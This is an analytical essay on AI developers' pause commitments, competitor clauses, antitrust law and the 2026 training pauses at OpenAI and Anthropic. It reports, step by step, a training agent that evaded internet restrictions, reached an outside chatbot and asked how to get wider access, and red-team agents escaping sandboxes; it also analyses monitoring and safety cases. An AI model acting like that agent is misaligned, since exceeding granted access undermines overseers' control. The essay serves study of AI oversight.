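Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to business partners during one. Such financial planning makes a promise to pause more credible, since few people would expect a company to keep a promise that might bankrupt it. By version 2.2, the company promised instead to run exercises and to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses were possible.

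Version 2.2 also gave Anthropic more ways to avoid stopping. If the company could not put the level 3 safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these measures failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It expected that this would rarely be necessary.

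The same version did contain a firm rule about training. If a model needed level 3 security, Anthropic would not train any model at least as capable until that security was in place. But it could continue training without the level 3 protections against misuse by customers. This was logical, because customers can't misuse an unreleased model, but it made the promised pause narrower than a commitment to stop training until it was safe to continue.

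OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets similar thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The condition for resuming development is weak as written, because OpenAI sets the standard it would have to meet. A company under pressure could set a low standard. Requiring an outside body to approve the standard would make that harder.

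### Clauses about competitors

Most of these texts let a developer relax its commitments if its rivals don't take the same care. A careful company that pauses while a careless one continues may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But any developer can point to a rival it considers careless, so a loosely worded clause could excuse breaking almost any commitment.

In a footnote to the first version of its framework, Anthropic said it would not measure its models' danger against the danger already created by other companies' language models, because this could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only if AI could help with the defence, and only in consultation with governments.

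Williams and Freund describe how the second version widened this exception. By version 2.2 it covered any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might" then lower its own requirements, since it would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The clause could apply based on a forecast, before a rival's model existed, and it set no standard of evidence for that forecast.

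OpenAI's equivalent clause is stricter. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released or built a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Drafters who must include a competitor clause could start from this one. Google DeepMind has no comparable procedure and warns only that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

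Anthropic reversed the arrangement in version 3.0. Under version 2.2 it had promised strong safeguards unless competitors behaved badly. It now promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or behaving well:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" here means that the model crosses the threshold for automating research.
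- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. It will not necessarily delay.

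These rules don't require Anthropic to delay in the case that worries people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. The duty under the first rule also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and pausing uses up that lead. A six-month lead therefore allows a pause of about six months at most, whether or not the safety work is finished.

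When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, it could hardly have claimed clear evidence that no competitor was near, because OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier. The second rule would have required Anthropic to know much about its rivals' private safeguards. The company admits that it will often lack the information to determine whether a rule applies.

The default therefore matters more than the exact wording of the conditions. Suppose two developers adopt the same policy and neither can find out what the other is doing. Neither can show that the policy's conditions are met, so both keep their safeguards under version 2.2, where the conditions trigger an exception, and both carry on under version 3.0, where they trigger the duty.

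In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The current policy adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even where no rule requires it. This may be sincere, but a company is always free to pause. Outsiders also have no way to check whether Anthropic has kept to this statement, because an internal discussion would be enough to satisfy it.

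### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. The overall risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company can't make the world safe by pausing alone. If careful companies paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

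Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, thought the design of the old policy was as much of a problem as the behaviour of competitors.

Readers generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at the next capability levels, to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. One of Karnofsky's arguments is that Anthropic had no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its business just as severely. The level 3 safeguards had been difficult but possible, and the policy had pushed many departments to work together on them. He found that this urgency disappeared when the goal looked out of reach. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement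 would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also described a distorting effect on risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could do the company extreme damage, so he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is an insider's account of the objection to heavy consequences discussed earlier. It deserves some weight because it is awkward for the company, although Karnofsky was arguing for the change.

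Karnofsky doubted that anyone would listen if a company paused to warn the world about a risk. A company can spend a long time unable to show that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic had been in that position with biological weapons for more than nine months after it applied the level 3 safeguards, despite running a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped work during such a period would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company near the front of a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down.

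Karnofsky's last argument was about honesty. He did not believe that any frontier developer would pause alone for a significant time because of a voluntary policy, so he thought it better to admit this early, in a reasoned revision, than to wait until a dangerous model was ready. Other companies, he argued, would learn from a last-minute change that safety promises lapse as soon as they become inconvenient. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He also thought that pausing alone might be right in some future situation, but had little confidence that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance.

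### The case against the change

Critics object first that people had relied on the promise. Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment, though it can point out that the policy always had an escape clause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The announcement of the first version said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The changelog for version 2.0 repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

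Someone who read those statements but not the footnotes would have expected a pause. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic gave the impression that it had made a binding promise and failed to correct that impression. They add that people may now be less confident that the company will keep its new commitments. Such a loss of confidence would affect more than this one clause, because nearly everything in a voluntary framework depends on the same trust.

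In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. But he credits the company for being open about this, because he thinks officially breaking a promise now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and much more than changing the policy just before a release.

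The second objection is the loss of a public warning. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal, because a company wouldn't give up revenue over a danger it didn't believe in, and that it could have moved others to address the collective action problem. Karnofsky disagrees about how governments and rivals would react. Neither side had much evidence in February 2026, since no frontier developer had tried a long pause on its own. Some developers did stop work later that year, which gives a partial test.

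Critics also fear that Anthropic has given other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on its policy, an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will copy the weaker promise without adding anything like the new reports and roadmap. This fear is reasonable, but Google DeepMind and xAI had already weakened some of their commitments in 2025 without Anthropic's example.

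Another criticism accepts the company's reasoning. If the real problem is collective action, strong regulation is the obvious solution. Williams and Freund recognise that the political climate makes this difficult, but they still judge that Anthropic is pushing for regulation less than its own reasoning suggests it should.

Their overall verdict is mixed. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying the new policy. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

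- It could keep the promise and actually pause when required, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came. It would then have a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they value its promise to try to match better ones that competitors adopt. They think that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

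Their list leaves out a short pause of fixed length. The old policy could have required a pause of several years, which is why Karnofsky thought it unrealistic. Anthropic could instead have promised to stop for 30 days when it could no longer show that a risk was low, publish its reasons and let the board decide what to do next. That would have kept some of the old policy's value as a warning, and the company could have predicted the disruption. Williams and Freund do suggest a related rule requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level.

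The collective action argument also doesn't fully justify Anthropic's change. It is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but the promise in version 2.2 was already conditional. It doesn't show why a company should continue by default when it can't tell what its rivals are doing. Karnofsky's points about unreachable goals and distorted assessments are better reasons for changing the default, since both problems would have existed under the old one even with the escape clause.

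### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when the collective action argument holds. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers are illustrative and give each developer's overall result, counting both profit and safety, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather pause together (3 points each) than race (2 each). But if B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, and if B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Continuing earns A 1 point more whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each instead of 3.

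Promises alone don't help here. Even if A knew that B would keep its promise, A would still do better by breaking its own. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each developer, whether or not the other pauses. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, if B pauses, A gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0.5 by continuing and 1 by pausing.

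The relevant figure is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If regulators catch and punish only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2 points. If one point were worth $100 million to a developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would equal a hundredth of a point, even if the state caught every breach.

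Public anger at a broken promise also works as a penalty, and it was supposed to bind Anthropic to its old pledge. But only the company that made the pledge faced that penalty. If A faces a penalty of 1.5 and B faces none, A pauses and gets 1, while B continues and gets 4. This illustrates Anthropic's complaint. Critics can reply that the table leaves out the effect of the alarm raised by A's pause. If the pause led a government to restrain B, A would do better than the table shows.

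Now suppose that a developer that continues alone gets only 2.5 instead of 4.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A continues | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses (3 against 2.5) and still does better by continuing if B continues (2 against 1), so each developer wants to do what the other does. Once both have promised to pause and each can see the other pausing, neither has a reason to cheat, and nobody needs to fine them.

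Fast verification could itself bring the number down to 2.5. Say A and B agree to pause for a year, but B secretly continues, and A finds out after three months and resumes work. B has the full advantage of continuing alone for a quarter of the year and races for the rest, so its average is a quarter of 4 plus three quarters of 2, or 2.5. A would also lose less, because it would pause alone for only three months. The advantage of cheating would shrink further if the developer that raced ahead feared an accident with its own model.

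Verification still has to be convincing, because the second game still has a stable outcome in which both developers continue. Suppose A thinks that B will pause with probability *q*. A then expects 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* from pausing and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q* from continuing, so pausing is better only if *q* is greater than two thirds. A half-point penalty for continuing reduces the trust A needs by lowering this threshold to one third.

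Trust becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose that A has four rivals, that the pause fails if any of them races, and that A is 90 per cent sure that each will pause, independently of the others. The chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just short of two thirds.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Such a company might not prefer a joint pause to a race. If B got only 1.5 from pausing together, it would continue in the second game whatever A did, and verification would only confirm that B was racing. A penalty of more than 1 point would still change its decision. Mutual promises can work among companies that want to slow down but not with one that wants to win, so a drafter needs to know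 which kind of rival the promise has to cover.

### Antitrust law and joint pauses

The agreement that solves the second game may be illegal in the United States. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier development until safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day. His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries and, eventually, worldwide coordination. The second step could include common capability checkpoints and limits on computing power, the kinds of training run or the use of AI to improve AI.

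The law firm Holland & Knight has analysed how competition law would treat such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge them in one of two ways:

- Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that a court doesn't ask what effect they had or why the companies made them. Price fixing is one example, and an agreement between competitors simply to restrict output is another.
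- Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. This approach is available when a restriction accompanies a legitimate joint project.

A court could see a joint pause as an agreement to produce less or to produce more slowly. If it saw the pause as an agreement to produce less, a safety justification would probably not save it. Even under the rule of reason, developers would have difficulty defending the pause, because courts mainly count benefits to competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. Holland & Knight cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected that defence.

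A company that signs a pause commitment risks antitrust suits from private parties, who can claim three times their losses. A customer who had been waiting for a better model might bring one. Holland & Knight also warns of difficulties outside antitrust, including trade secrets, directors' duties to shareholders and state AI laws. Verification could add to the antitrust risk, since competitors who exchange details of their training plans may appear to be coordinating their business.

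Lawyers and developers have proposed several ways round the obstacle, and they differ in how much of a pause they would allow.

The legally safest course is for each company to act alone. Amodei's first step needs no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators without waiting for other companies. A developer can also decide on its own to pause, and it can publish the conditions under which it would do so. If several developers published similar conditions, they might get close to a mutual promise without agreeing on one. Anthropic's rules about competitors could work this way if others copied them. But a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to an illegal agreement, so a lawyer would need to review the wording.

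Companies could also cooperate on safety without agreeing on timetables. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A court would treat the two very differently. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, though Holland & Knight regards it as partial. If the companies have notified the government of a project, courts apply the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. Cooperating in this way would help developers build better safeguards, but it leaves out the promise about timing that makes up a pause.

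Amodei suggests coordination "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Officials could bring the companies together, approve the terms and decide not to prosecute. That would reduce the antitrust risk considerably, but a federal decision not to sue doesn't normally stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. A later administration could also take a different view.

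Only Congress could remove most of the antitrust uncertainty. It could exempt agreements that meet set conditions (a safe harbour). A narrow exemption might cover only pauses that respond to a stated danger, last for a limited time and are open to every frontier developer. A government body would check that the companies don't use their meetings to discuss prices or customers. Congress could instead order all developers to pause in certain circumstances, so that they wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. Competitors can lobby together for either law, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners would benefit.

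## What happened when developers paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed important work in the second half of 2026. Each company acted alone, so neither needed an agreement that might break antitrust law. Both prefer to call this "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's delays but still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

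| Pause | Trigger | Activity stopped | Activity continued | Length | Restart condition | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Astra work that met new security rules | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | Not strictly; no model was yet classed as Critical |
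| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | Not strictly, for the same reason |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models | 11 days at most | Gap closed and further attack tests done | Arguably; Astra was Critical by then |
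| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Release planned for October | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | At least seven weeks | OpenAI's safety standards met | Probably |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed its models' break-ins during tests | Higher-risk training environments; outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement | No |
| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher safety standard, not an incident | Start of pretraining for the next model | Work on safety; sale of existing models | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic satisfied with its progress | No |
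| Anthropic, general release | Concern about misuse | General release of some newer models | Other releases | Still in force on 30 November | Better misuse classifiers | Not under its rules on delay |

### Whether the companies had to stop

When a model under development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Work may therefore continue if the company's leaders judge the safeguards good enough. This is a narrower commitment than the one Fortune (2026) described in August, when it reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical.

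OpenAI's two-week halt went somewhat further than its framework required. In August the company had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The halt also covered its latest models generally, whereas the framework's duty applies model by model.

The September pause has a stronger basis in the framework. Astra was at the Critical level by then, and its escape from a training environment was good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but OpenAI could have argued that its monitoring compensated for this. OpenAI also had a duty not to release a model at the High level or above without sufficient safeguards, and that duty probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra.

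Anthropic had no comparable duty. Its current policy requires it to delay only when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safeguards, and it did not claim that either condition was met. Anthropic had also not yet declared that its threshold for automated research was met when it decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI stopped work in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided workload by workload what could resume. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning followed, while staff hardened the research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses.

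After the two weeks, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That is a sensible order for any pause, because a company that also stops its safety research can't do the work needed to justify resuming.

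Some restart conditions were much easier to check than others. An engineer can check whether a workload runs in an environment with the required isolation. But for its largest planned run, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and it did not publish how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

It is also hard to tell what would make OpenAI pause in this way again. The company cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra in its announcement, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Outsiders can't tell whether the attack or the evidence alone would have led to the pause.

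OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about its plans for Astra, a White House official confirmed to Axios. The public learned of the two-week halt on 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in another OpenAI training run bypassed its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives a detailed account based on OpenAI's report.

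1. The agent's task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post, using a set of clues. It was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web.
2. Its search tool returned unrelated results. The agent tried to query other search engines directly, but the restrictions blocked it.
3. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found a copy of the benchmark in the stored web pages and searched it for the answer. This did not settle the question.
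4. It tried to contact a public chatbot. The restrictions blocked the direct request, but the agent found an indirect route that they did not cover.
5. It tested the route with a question about the capital of France and received the right answer.
6. It sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to reach more of the internet.
7. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later.
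8. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether it ought to have been stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert.
9. OpenAI then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools.

Nobody appears to have been harmed, and the agent was trying to answer a harmless question. But its last four questions were about gaining more access than it had been given. OpenAI counts such behaviour as misalignment. The training process had already penalised it, but OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model.

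The monitoring worked, but staff responded poorly. If this alert had top priority, they overran OpenAI's 30-minute limit, set in August, by two hours. To avoid similar confusion, a rule for stopping should say what people must do when the automatic stop fails and name one person who must do it.

OpenAI paused its other work because the incident had undermined its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's argument for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. Other training runs relied on similar restrictions, so the same gap could have weakened the case for them too.

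One failed assumption can greatly increase the risk even if the other holds. The chance of an escape that nobody notices is the chance of an escape multiplied by the chance that monitoring misses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had put these at 1 per cent and 5 per cent, giving a 0.05 per cent chance of an unnoticed escape, or 1 in 2,000. Once an agent has a reliable way out, the chance of an escape rises to nearly 100 per cent. The chance of an unnoticed escape then rises to nearly 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, which is about a hundred times higher even though the monitoring is as good as before.

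This makes a safety case useful for pauses as well as approvals. The failure of any assumption can serve as a trigger, and "an agent has reached the live internet" is much easier to establish than "the model can automate AI research". The developer still chooses the assumptions, and if they were vague, the triggers would be too.

### How training resumed

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems.

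The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these weaknesses let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

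The second condition was weak because OpenAI promised only to run the tests, not to reach a particular result. It later reported that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder ways. A stronger condition would have set a standard in advance, for example that new attacks of a stated length, run after the last fix, must produce no undetected escape.

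OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. It seems to have counted from 20 September, when it stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so its other work probably stopped for less time.

The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published results from a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, carried out earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

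In November OpenAI described a more permanent system. The company prepares safety cases for training and divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during research, when it knows least about the model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

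A standing review should work better than a pause improvised after an incident, because the company has to make its argument before the run begins, when stopping is still easy. The weakness of OpenAI's review is that no outside body has to agree with the company's argument. OpenAI wrote that its internal safety group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

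OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own off switch. The Control Room should prevent a repeat of the failed automatic stop, but it won't help if staff spend two hours deciding whether to give the command.

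OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI said it was still holding the model back.

### Anthropic's pauses and delays

The day after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models. Given those dates, the pause may already have been under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one.

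Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger step. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that Anthropic "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" by January.

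Mathur described in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* how Anthropic planned to use the time. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before building a significant new algorithm into training, it would assess whether the algorithm made models less safe or harder to monitor.

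These details count in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to announce a delay would not need to take staff off model development. But they only describe effort. The restart of training depends on Anthropic being satisfied, and it has not published a level of security or alignment that the new model must reach first.

Amodei also promised that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. The promise falls short of the standards for a usable pause commitment because its trigger is only what the company's leaders believe, and no test could show that they had broken it.

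### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day delay after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The delay is meant to prevent "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

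The two-week wait gives staff time to study a new model before it can affect the next one. Without it, a model with a hidden flaw could write code or training data for its successor within hours of being finished. Two weeks is long enough for many tests, but probably too short to find problems that appear only after long use.

The research time Anthropic loses by waiting 14 days depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose it makes capability research *s* times as fast as the previous model did. Without the wait, research that would take the old model *W* days takes *W*/*s* days. With the wait, Anthropic works at the old speed for 14 days and at the new speed after that, which takes 14 + (*W* − 14)/*s* days in total. The wait therefore delays the research by 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

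| Speed-up from the new model | Delay caused by the wait |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days |
| 2 times | 7 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days |

If each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, the wait sets Anthropic back a day or two per model. A promise that easy to keep is weak evidence of what the company would do when a model could double the speed of research. However, the delay can never exceed 14 days per model, which makes this promise more believable than a promise of an open-ended pause.

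Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, calls the exemption for safety work the weakest part. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research and which as capability research, and many could be either. A tool that finds errors in training code makes a model safer and the next one quicker to build. A drafter could narrow the exemption by requiring staff to register each exempt project before the 14 days begin and log the computing power it uses.

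### What the pauses cost

InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic's Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while OpenAI was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding that model, at least, looks like a real sacrifice by OpenAI, since customers who wanted the newest system could buy one elsewhere.

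The releases are weaker evidence about the training pauses, because a model launched two days after a rival stops training was already finished, and any lead that OpenAI lost in September would show up in models released months later. OpenAI's August pause did not keep it from releasing a model for long either. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), 27 days after promising to slow the model's development.

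The length of a pause is easier to judge against the developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and that their lead over the main Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. An 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. Anthropic's delay would use up nearly half, if its next model arrives six weeks later as a result. The setback may be smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods before the training run begins and then train a better model.

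Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier decision, which attracted less attention, to hold back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. That is his own estimate, but keeping a finished model from customers for four months is a more visible loss than starting a training run late.

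Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of its November announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close because a major index was adding the company, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. It still counts slightly against Karnofsky's worry that a company that paused for safety would lose investors to its rivals, though he had in mind a pause that might last years.

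OpenAI also had reasons to stop apart from its promises. One agent had already escaped, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, new victims and more attention from regulators. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a company that cared only about money would have been reckless to keep training in an environment with a known security hole.

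### What nobody outside could require or verify

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know its delay had happened. The company had not published the original November date, and it alone will decide when the work is good enough to begin. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to verify from outside. For 22 days in October, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought its training was still paused.

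The best outside evidence for Anthropic's delay comes from securities law. In a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for "more than a month", and listed this as a business risk. Tech Trenches, though hostile to the announcement, accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing is therefore useful evidence of the delay, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards improved.

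The evidence from 2026 supports limited trust. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to give up weeks of work without a clear legal duty, and in some cases without a duty under their own policies. A purely cynical view of voluntary frameworks would have predicted less. But, as with the threshold decisions, neither company was waiting for a safeguard it did not know how to build. OpenAI's training pauses ended after repairs that took days or weeks, and Anthropic expects to finish its work by January.

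These events also suggest that the developer should not be the only one deciding when to restart. OpenAI resumed its largest run in August after weeks of hardening and testing, and less than a month later an agent found a way out that the company had missed. OpenAI may well have noticed so quickly because it had expanded its monitoring during the August pause. An independent tester might have missed the gap too, but would not have had a training schedule to protect.

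Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, welcomed the summer's slowdowns but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Part of that would be easy to write into a framework. A developer could file the planned start date of each major training run with an outside body before any delay, so that others could check a later claim to have postponed it. It could also promise to announce the start and end of every pause within a day, along with the test results that justified the restart.

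## Checking a developer from outside

If a developer files the planned start date of a training run with an outside body, that body still has to find out when the run actually began. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so an outside check is only as useful as the share of that evidence the checker sees.

To confirm a risk report, an outside reviewer needs its full text, the results of all the relevant tests (including any the developer left out) and records showing whether each safeguard was working. Anthropic's contractor chats show why the records matter. The company believed its weapons classifiers covered those chats, so its staff would have given a reviewer the same wrong answer they gave the public. A reviewer who sampled the traffic could have found the gap. If 1 in 100 exchanges had no filter, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at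 least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But Anthropic had labelled the chats as internal use, so a sample of "customer" traffic might have contained none of them. The reviewer should therefore decide which traffic to sample from.

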